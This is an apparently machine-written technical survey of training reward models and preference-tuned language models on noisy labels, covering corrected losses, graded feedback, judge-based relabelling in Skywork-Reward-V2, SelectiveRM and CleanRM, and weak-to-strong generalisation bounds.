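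The corrected loss has the opposite weakness, because it never stops pushing the model to fit each label more strongly. The gradient from each label normally shrinks as the model comes to agree with it. The correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient's size, where ε is the flip rate. This constant is 0.33 at 20% flips and 2 at 40%. A model that can memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering its loss by widening the score gap in favour of the labelled response on every pair, including the flipped ones. The guarantee from Chowdhury and colleagues rules this out by assuming that the model's parameters are bounded.

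A simpler way to get the right scores from unlimited data is to fit q directly, using (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) as the predicted probability of the label. On average, this loss is lowest at the true scores, and it never exceeds −ln ε on a single label. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless reject it because its average differs from the clean loss.

All of these corrections need a flip rate, which real projects don't know. Estimating it from disagreement between labellers is risky because labellers also disagree on close calls. Suppose one response's true lead over another is 1 point and nobody makes mistakes, but a developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped. A model trained with the corrected loss would then learn a lead of about 2 points.

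Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the noise rate by cross-validation. On HH-RLHF they assumed 10%, and the corrected loss improved Llama-2's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing. *CompassDPO* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports less favourable results. With 10 to 30% of safety preferences flipped, both the corrected loss and label smoothing slowed the decline in performance, but it was still noticeable.

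### How separation between examples protects against flips

Im and Li prove that ordinary training, without any correction, can tolerate a high flip rate if the data is well separated. They represent each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, as the last layer of a language model roughly does. The prompts form two clusters, and the correct answer is one word for the first cluster and another word for the second. A parameter γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters point in different enough directions, training stops early, and the flip rate satisfies

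ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(ln N / N) )

for N training examples, then with high probability the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

c × exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where c is a constant. The tolerated flip rate approaches ½ as the data grows. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples narrows the gap to ½ almost eightfold. The flip rate doesn't appear in the error bound at all, so below the threshold the guarantee is as good as with clean labels. Concentration matters a great deal. With 4,096 dimensions, the exponential term is about 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and below one in a million at γ = 0.2.

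For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. As ε approaches 50%, the error rises roughly linearly towards ½.

Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods on statements that do or don't express a certain attitude. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates when its internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart. An instruction-tuned version separated the statements better and tolerated more flips, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated fewer. This fits the earlier finding that pretrained image features protect a classifier from noisy labels.

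In this setting, the preferred response depends only on which cluster the prompt belongs to, so the task is much closer to two-class classification than to judging long answers. In a typical preference pair, both responses may be fluent and mostly correct, and differ only subtly. The theorem explains why a model can learn easy comparisons from very noisy labels, but doesn't guarantee that it can learn such subtle ones.

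### When most labels contradict the reward

Averaging relies on fewer than half of the labels being flipped, which isn't always true of human preferences. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people compared clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward calculated by the simulator 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

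If these flips were random, at rates of 60% and 55%, a reward model would learn the reverse of the true reward, and more data would make its wrong predictions more confident. Reversing every label would reduce the flip rates to 40% and 45%, but developers without access to the true reward would have no reason to do that.

Controllers trained on these preferences nevertheless performed fairly well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 on the first dataset and 89 on the second, while an older method scored 76 and 75. Random flips at these rates should have ruined the controllers' performance. In the researchers' tests on a simulated four-legged robot, every preference-based method got worse as the flip rate approached 50%.

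One possible explanation is that the preferences contributed little. The controllers also learned from recorded movements, and for the pen tasks Yang and colleagues added a term that encourages imitating them. Another possible explanation is that people were judging something sensible that the simulator's formula doesn't measure well, in which case calling 60% of their choices noise is misleading. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves averaging away the contradictions. A third method scored only 4 and 14 on the same data, so the data didn't guarantee good performance.

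### Graded preferences

Many projects ask annotators how much better one response is than another, then discard much of that detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3. Its annotators chose among four strengths of preference, but its developers merged the two strongest levels and discarded pairs rated at either of the other two.

Liu and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "same" 0.5 and "worse" 0. If Z is that number and P is the model's probability that the first response is better, the loss is

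−Z ln P − (1 − Z) ln(1 − P)

With only the values 0 and 1, this is the ordinary loss.

The argument for finer grades is that they make labels vary less. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. With two options, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. With three options, it could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. If annotators could report 0.8 directly, the variance would be zero.

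The theorem states this in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. The complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary labels, and never lower than with labels that give the exact share of people who prefer each response. The theorem requires that the loss changes linearly with Z, as it does here, and that the average grade for every pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Lower complexity gives a tighter bound on the model's error, but doesn't prove that a particular model will be more accurate.

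Liu and colleagues simulated the grades in their experiments instead of collecting them from humans. They used a large existing reward model to calculate a preference probability for each of about 80,000 pairs, and sampled grades that satisfied their assumption exactly. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, five times each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

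| Feedback | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability ("oracle") | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a single middle option. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, each model's scores were within about half a point of each other, no more than the variation between runs. The gain on RewardBench may also come from copying a better model. The model that supplied the grades ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer grades pass on more of what it has learned, so human annotators' grades might not have the same effect.

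A second experiment shows that ties can be useful. With the number of training pairs fixed at 32,768, replacing a quarter to three quarters of the clear preferences with ties raised accuracy on the original dataset by up to 1.7 points, but made no consistent difference on RewardBench. Training only on ties gave accuracy at or below chance, because a model can fit those labels perfectly by giving every response the same score. Discarding a true tie loses the information that its two responses should have similar scores.

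### Whether annotators can grade reliably enough

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used grades from real people. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain comparisons on a seven-level scale, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Instead of assigning a number to each grade in advance, their method learns where one grade ends and the next begins. It places six thresholds along the scale of score differences, and the probability of a grade at or below a threshold ζ is

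1 / (1 + exp(−(ζ − Δ)))

If annotators are reluctant to use the top grade, for example, training can move its threshold further out.

The researchers compared this with three simpler ways of using the grades, across three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks. The best version of their method, which uses the same thresholds for "better" and "worse", had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. Simpler methods scored highest in most of the rest, so learning the thresholds helps on balance but not reliably.

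Only one comparison tests training with grades against training without them. Both models were Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2. The one trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry made 433 errors on RewardBench, and the one trained with the graded method made 282. When the models erred, the wrong response led by an average of 3.8 points in the first model and 0.5 in the second. This smaller lead is less impressive than it looks, because the graded method adds a penalty that keeps its thresholds small and can shrink all of its scores. A point may therefore not mean the same thing in the two models.

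The model was much worse at predicting the grades themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact matches on validation data, but in their results the model matched only 29.7% of the 448 test grades exactly, compared with 60.2% on the training data. It came within one level on 72.5% of the test examples. The large gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the model memorised many grades that didn't follow from the content of the responses.

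They also corrupted the grades by moving each one up or down one level at random on the seven-level scale. The average RewardBench score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original grades, which suggests that the exact grade matters little. The moves never reversed a preference, although they could turn a slight preference into a tie. The researchers describe the result as robustness to systematic errors in how annotators use the scale, but the test doesn't cover annotators who all lean the same way, because the moves go up and down equally often and cancel out on average, except at the ends of the scale.

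Replacing grades with random ones did more damage, giving scores of 0.804 with a quarter replaced and 0.757 with half. Three of the seven grades favour the wrong response in a clear pair, so these replacement rates correspond to flip rates of about 11% and 21%. The score therefore began to fall at a lower flip rate than in the tests with binary labels, but small differences may be chance, since scores in the other corruption test ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 in no clear order.

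Real annotators probably don't meet the assumption behind the theorem from Liu and colleagues. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75, three quarters of people should agree with that judgment on average. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the same people repeated such a choice only 59% of the time (29 comparisons, 95% confidence interval about 41% to 74%), and the researchers left these pairs out of their later tests. Cautious annotators can also understate a preference. If 95% of people prefer a response but annotators call it only "slightly better", the model learns a lead of 1.1 points instead of 2.9.

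Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the grade a definite meaning, but annotators must then estimate other people's opinions instead of stating their own. A project could instead have a second group judge a sample of the "slightly better" pairs. If the second group makes the same choice 60% of the time, 0.6 is a better value for the grade than 0.75.

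## Relabelling preference data with a learned judge

Developers can have a learned judge check each label, then keep it, drop it or flip it. The judge can be a reward model, or a language model used to choose the better of two responses. A corrected loss instead leaves flipped labels in the data and adjusts training to allow for them.

Suppose annotators pick the better response in 75% of pairs and a judge picks it in 80%, with independent errors. They agree on 65% of pairs, and about 92% of those labels are correct. On the other 35%, the judge is right only 57% of the time, so flipping the labels to match the judge gains little. If the judge were 95% accurate, it would be right in 86% of disagreements, and flipping would fix far more labels than it broke.

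### How Skywork-Reward-V2 filters 40 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tried this on 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public collections. Some of the original labels came from people and many from language models, so the project cleaned up both kinds. People and language models first worked through about a million pairs together, in eight rounds:

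1. **Verify a gold set by hand.** Language models write notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs. Annotators correct the notes and decide which response is better. They must look up factual claims in a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they may not leave the decision to a model. They discard pairs they can't decide.
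2. **Find the reward model's weak spots.** The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled, and tests it on the gold set. For each gold pair it gets wrong, they retrieve eight similar unverified pairs. If it gives the correct choice a probability p above 50%, they retrieve 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four at 60% and one at 90%.
3. **Label the retrieved pairs with language models.** Each prompt includes up to eight similar gold pairs as examples. Several models answer repeatedly, with the two responses in random order, and the team combines their answers.

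The team then filtered the remaining pairs without human labelling, using a second reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs. A pair kept its original label if both the second model and either the main reward model or the language models agreed with that label. About 26 million pairs passed, and the other 14 million were rejected.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents each. At that pace, they would have made roughly 100,000 gold labels, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

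### What each part of the pipeline contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on an early version of the data. After each round, they trained a reward model on everything collected so far and measured its average score on standard benchmarks, where the task is to pick the better response.

| Training pairs | At the start | After round 3 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, unfiltered | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
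| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels flipped | 73.0 | 78.8 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better reward model than the one the team started with. But 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

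Flipping the rejected pairs added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. A human check of the automatic filtering may explain the difference. People agreed with 92% of the flips chosen by the team's two reward models, but with only 57 to 61% of those chosen by older reward models, which is close to the 50% at which flipping breaks as many labels as it fixes. People also agreed with 86% of the labels that the team's filter kept, compared with 69 to 72% for the older models.

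In the final version, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their preference labels flipped raised the average to 88.6, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

To compare human and model labels, the team ran single-round experiments on a smaller set. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the language models' prompts was worth 0.9 points. But the human annotators had a lot of help, and a further experiment took it away:

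| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The language models' notes as well | 72.1 |
| The notes, a search engine and language models | 74.2 |

Each row with new labels used a different set of pairs. In a check before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could be chance. The large gain came from people who checked their answers with tools, while neither people alone nor models alone improved the data much.

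The trained reward model can also beat the language models that helped label its data. All of those language models combined averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. The reward model trained on the curated pairs averaged about the same, and the one that also used flipped pairs averaged 88.6. The model that used flipped pairs predicted human votes better than the combined language models (79.8% against 75.7%), but did worse on two benchmarks with checkable answers (87.2 against 89.6, and 83.4 against 87.8). A small model can probably learn what people like from many examples more easily than it can learn to check a difficult solution.

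### SelectiveRM and CleanRM: little or no clean data

Two methods from another research group need far less human checking. Both reduce ratings of single responses to good or bad and learn from those labels instead of from preference pairs.

SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, uses no clean labels at all. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match two collections of items. Here, it matches the responses with their observed labels to the same responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j is

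C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

where z is a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and response, r_i is the label, r̂_j is the prediction and ℓ is the loss between them. A label is cheap to match if the model predicts something close to it for a similar response.

The method matches only a fraction κ of the data, so it can leave out the labels that fit worst. If an accurate, polite answer is labelled "bad" but the model rates similar answers "good", that label will probably stay unmatched. At each training step, the method recalculates the predictions, solves the matching problem and updates the reward model on the matched labels. It sets κ to one minus the share of wrong labels, which it estimates with confident learning.

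CleanRM, from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, adds a small set of clean labels, equal to 5% of the training data in the main experiments. A small network estimates two flip rates for every response: μ, the chance that a good response gets the label "bad", and ν, the chance that a bad one gets the label "good". With 1 for good and 0 for bad, the method turns each observed label r into

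(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

If μ is 30% and ν is 10%, a label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a label of 0 becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but their averages equal the true labels. A good response gets 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a bad one gets 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

The method needs clean labels because the flip rates can't be determined from noisy labels alone. Training adjusts the estimated rates until the corrected labels align with the clean labels of similar responses, again using optimal transport. The reward model then learns from a loss corrected with these rates. If μ and ν were equal and the same for every response, this loss would be the corrected loss from Chowdhury and colleagues.

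Both papers added noise to existing labels. The SelectiveRM paper flipped 20% of the labels in each class for its main test. The CleanRM paper made some labels more likely to flip than others, based on the predictions of a reward model trained on clean labels. The table shows results from the CleanRM tests. R² is the share of the variation in clean test labels that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

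| Dataset | Source of the labels treated as clean | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | People | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In its own tests, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31, from 0.40 to 0.46 and from 0.64 to 0.77 on the same three datasets. Forcing it to match every label cut R² on HelpSteer to 0.26, so leaving some labels out helps.

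CleanRM's lead over the best earlier method that also uses clean labels was smaller, at 0.01 to 0.05. On each dataset, several older methods had a lower mean absolute error than CleanRM. Replacing its separate flip rates with a single rate for all responses reduced R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. The drop is large, but the injected noise varied between responses in the way CleanRM assumes.

Language models trained with better reward models were also safer. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 after training with the ordinary reward model, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.79 with CleanRM.

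It is less clear how well either method would handle human errors. Pan and colleagues used confident learning to estimate that 1 to 6% of the labels in their three test datasets were wrong, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another collection of human preferences. They took the low figures as a sign that the three datasets could serve as a clean standard, and did not test SelectiveRM on HH-RLHF or SHP. But confident learning misses consistent errors, so UltraFeedback may look clean because GPT-4 makes the same mistakes throughout. SelectiveRM has the same weakness, since it assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones. Both methods also start from a reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences.

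### Model judges compared with single annotators

The fairest way to compare a judge with a human annotator is to test both against the majority of other people. In 2023, AlpacaFarm's model-based annotators matched the human majority about 65% of the time, almost as often as a single held-out person did. The more recent test by Omar and colleagues can't show how judges compare with people on preferences, because people agreed with each other too little in most of the preference datasets it used.

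*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) uses a similar design for 70 research proposals. It measures how closely four language models agree with the combined scores of a human panel, and compares this with how closely individual reviewers agree with the panel. The comparison favours the reviewers if their own scores count towards the panel's.

Liu and colleagues compared labellers with their gold labels, each of which reflects a careful check by an annotator and not a majority vote:

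| Labeller | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

People working without language models did better than the models alone, but worse than the models with human guidance and examples. The gold labels came from annotators who could consult language models, so they favour labellers with similar help. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better on their own, at least on objective pairs.

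### Where judges lag: research proposals

Judging research proposals is harder, because nobody can look up the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. That researcher's preference is the gold label.

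The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the gold labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experts would match the gold labels 77% of the time, based on scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. With so few pairs, the 60% and 77% figures each have a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing but probably worse than the experts. Even a perfect judge would match only about 87% of the gold labels, by the earlier two-class formula, because the labels are individual opinions.

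The 77% also depends on heavy filtering. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% among strongly confident post-discussion judgements, and requiring a two-point gap raised it to about 80%. The benchmark therefore contains the comparisons that experts find clearest, and the models still did badly on them.

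One commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

Some of the models' failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

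Examples of other researchers' judgements helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. In the Skywork project, human-verified examples clearly helped, perhaps because its annotators followed shared guidelines and discarded pairs they couldn't rank.

Judges can also be too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), language models approved about 65% of unsound research proposals, whether the gold labels came from conference reviews or from experts who had read only the proposals. A harsher prompt raised the share of unsound proposals they rejected from 35% to 85%. But their average F1 against the expert labels rose only from 0.49 to 0.57, so they probably also rejected many more sound proposals.

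### When similar models supply the benchmark labels

A reward model trained on a language model's judgements may do well on a benchmark only because a similar model labelled the benchmark. We can look for this effect in the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on many existing datasets. The table compares the models' scores on two benchmarks. One uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers, and the other uses GPT-4 ratings that people checked.

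| Training data | Labelled by | Human votes | GPT-4 ratings | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | People | 69.4 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

The Chatbot Arena data gave the best predictions of human votes of any existing dataset compared, but it looks poor on average. UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, does better on GPT-4's ratings. These differences may not come only from the labels, because the Chatbot Arena data also contains the kinds of question that the site's visitors ask.

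The Skywork reward models also do worse relative to GPT-4o when people supply the test labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2 on the seven benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o's 70.4. But on the team's own set of human-labelled pairs, it agreed with people 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o on both, by 15 points on the benchmarks but only 7 on the human labels.

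Circularity can't explain all of the improvement. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier open model. On problems with checkable answers, it scored 83.4, compared with 64.4. The team removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. This helps prevent the model from memorising test questions, but the model can still share the benchmark labeller's preferences, such as one for long answers.

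Researchers can look for favouritism by comparing judges from several companies. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each score the same 3,000 messages, which come from models made by all three companies. If one judge rates its own company's messages higher than the other two judges do, it may be biased towards them. This comparison would miss a bias that all three judges share. To find one, researchers would need questions with checkable answers, or labels from people who worked without a model's help.

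## Strong pretrained models trained on weak labels or on their own

The pretrained image model DINOv2 needed noisy labels only to connect its features to class names. Something similar can happen with language models and harder concepts. Pretraining on large amounts of text may give a model an internal representation of whether a claim is true or a review is positive. The labels then mainly identify which concept the task is about, and fairly bad labels can be enough for that.

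### The experiments of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what happens when people supervise models more capable than themselves. They used small models as stand-ins for the people. First they fine-tuned a small "teacher" on gold labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a larger "student" on the teacher's labels. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. They also trained the student on gold labels to get a ceiling, and measured

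performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models came from the same family as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the most helpful addition |
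|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, each with two classes | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Larger gains when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| ChatGPT preference pairs | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points more |

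On the language datasets, it helped to add a second loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. The combined loss works like training on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's current answer. If the two terms have equal weight and the student disagrees with a label, the target is split 50:50 between the two answers, so a wrong label no longer trains the student to assign all its probability to the wrong class.

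The result for reward modelling was much weaker. Random errors in the human test labels can't explain this, because they pull every accuracy towards 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, and so shrink the fraction's numerator and denominator equally. Burns and colleagues left the cause open, but they found that it helped to train the student to predict the text of the prompts and responses before using any preference labels. This suggests that the pretrained models represented response quality less clearly than, say, the sentiment of a review.

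Another experiment supports the idea that weak labels bring out a concept the model already has. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with gold labels on the student's internal activations scored 72%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. When the researchers first fine-tuned the student on weak labels, the same kind of classifier scored 78%, so the weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the activations despite their errors. Larger students also reproduced fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to do so.

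Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why these results may overstate how well strong models would do when trained on human labels. Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce human mistakes more easily than those of a small model. The pretraining text also probably contained many similar questions with answers. For the largest models, five gold-labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks, so the knowledge was not hard to elicit.

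### Why disagreement can measure the gain

In these experiments, students that disagreed more with their teachers tended to gain more. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved a version of this for regression with squared-error loss.

Suppose two items each have a true value of 5, and a teacher predicts 8 for one and 4 for the other. The teacher's mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The student's features are the same for both items, so it must predict the same value for both, and the value that best fits the teacher's predictions is 6. The student's mean squared error is 1, and its mean squared disagreement with the teacher is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by 4, which equals their mean squared disagreement.

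In the general argument, each model is a point whose coordinates are its predictions for all the items. The squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their predictions. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. The assumptions are that the truth is in the set of reachable points and that this set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

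Now draw a triangle between the truth, the student and the teacher. The angle at the student must be at least 90°. If it were smaller, a short step from the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. That step stays inside the set, so the student couldn't have been at the nearest point. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90°, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the other two squares, as in Pythagoras's theorem. With f for the truth, w for the weak teacher and s for the student, this gives

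E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(w − f)²] − E[(s − w)²]

The last term is the disagreement, called misfit. The set is convex if training changes only the model's last linear layer, as in the linear classifier on DINOv2's features. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on artificial and real data. A second theorem covers a finite sample and a student that can only approximate the truth, but it adds error terms that shrink as the sample grows and the approximation improves.

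Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the student has improved. If the true values in the example were 8 and 4, the teacher would be perfect and the student would still predict 6 for both. The disagreement would again be 4, but all of it would be the student's error. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the student can represent the truth. It also guarantees no improvement when the student can copy the teacher exactly, since the disagreement is then zero.

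### Extending the argument to classification

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, to which the squared-error result doesn't apply. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it with Bregman divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two predictions are. Each comes from a convex function ψ:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

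This is the height of the curve ψ at x above its tangent at y. With ψ(x) = x², it is the squared difference. With ψ(x) = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x), it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the model can't change.

The Pythagorean inequality holds for all of these divergences, but most of them depend on the order of x and y. The guarantee requires the student to minimise D(student, teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises D(teacher, student). Suppose the student cannot distinguish two items that each have a 0.9 probability of belonging to class 1, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

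| | Prediction for the two items | Cross-entropy with the truth | Gain over the teacher | Disagreement that training minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.51 | | |
| Student, ordinary direction | 0.70 for both | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Student, reversed direction | 0.75 for both | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The ordinary student averages the teacher's probabilities, and the reversed student averages the teacher's log-odds. Both improve on the teacher, but only the reversed student's gain is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher.

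Standard classifiers don't form a convex set, because an average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's features. This adds an error term to the guarantee that shrinks to zero as k grows, and about 100 classifiers were enough in their experiments.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the assumptions that the set is convex and contains the truth. They average over all the teachers that random variation in training could have produced. The expected gain is then at least the disagreement minus a remainder, which is zero if the student's predictions match the average of the teachers that could have produced that student. Some mistakes made by teachers trained on different samples cancel in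 this average, as the independent errors of annotators do. In experiments, students trained on the combined predictions of several teachers had a lower test loss than students trained on the predictions of one.

On preference data, students trained with reversed cross-entropy also stayed accurate when the teacher's probabilities were moved almost to 50%, while the accuracy of students trained the ordinary way dropped quickly. A mixed loss, which uses the reversed form only where the teacher is unsure, raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 66.0% to 69.2% for a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher. It made no difference for the smallest pair of models (66.2% with either loss). These figures compare students with one another, so they measure the benefit of the loss, not the gain over the teacher.

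### Too much training and too many labels

The geometric argument describes the result of training if the student can't copy the teacher's errors. A large network often can copy them, and then the result depends on how long it trains. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed an artificial two-class task in which each item contains an easy clue to its class, a hard clue or both. The teacher is a linear network that can learn only the easy clues, so it guesses on items that have only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both.

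The student learns the hard clues from items that contain both easy and hard clues. The teacher labels those items correctly because of the easy clue, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard clue means. It can then classify the items on which the teacher was guessing. Oh and colleagues proved that, with plenty of data, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true class of every training item, including those the teacher mislabelled.

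In a simulation, 30% of the items had only hard clues and the teacher was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 75 of the teacher's labels did no better than the teacher, but one trained on 2,000 did. A student trained on 20,000 labels became almost perfect, then lost its advantage over the teacher as training continued. This decline resembles the late memorisation of random errors, though Oh and colleagues observed it in experiments and did not prove it. Results on modified handwritten digits were less clear. The student was 1.4 points worse than its teacher with 500 labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500, but students' scores typically varied by 1 to 4 points between runs.

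Burns and colleagues had already seen the same kind of decline when the teacher was much smaller than the student, sometimes before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point, as judged by gold labels, recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap for reward models and 15 for language tasks. Noisy held-out labels can identify that point if their errors are random, but a teacher's errors are not. On the language tasks, using weak labels to choose when to stop recovered 10 points less than using gold labels.

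Even a student with no advantage over its teacher can outperform it. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and both are trained to fit their labels exactly with the smallest possible coefficients. The student outperforms the teacher only if the number of teacher-labelled examples falls within a certain range.

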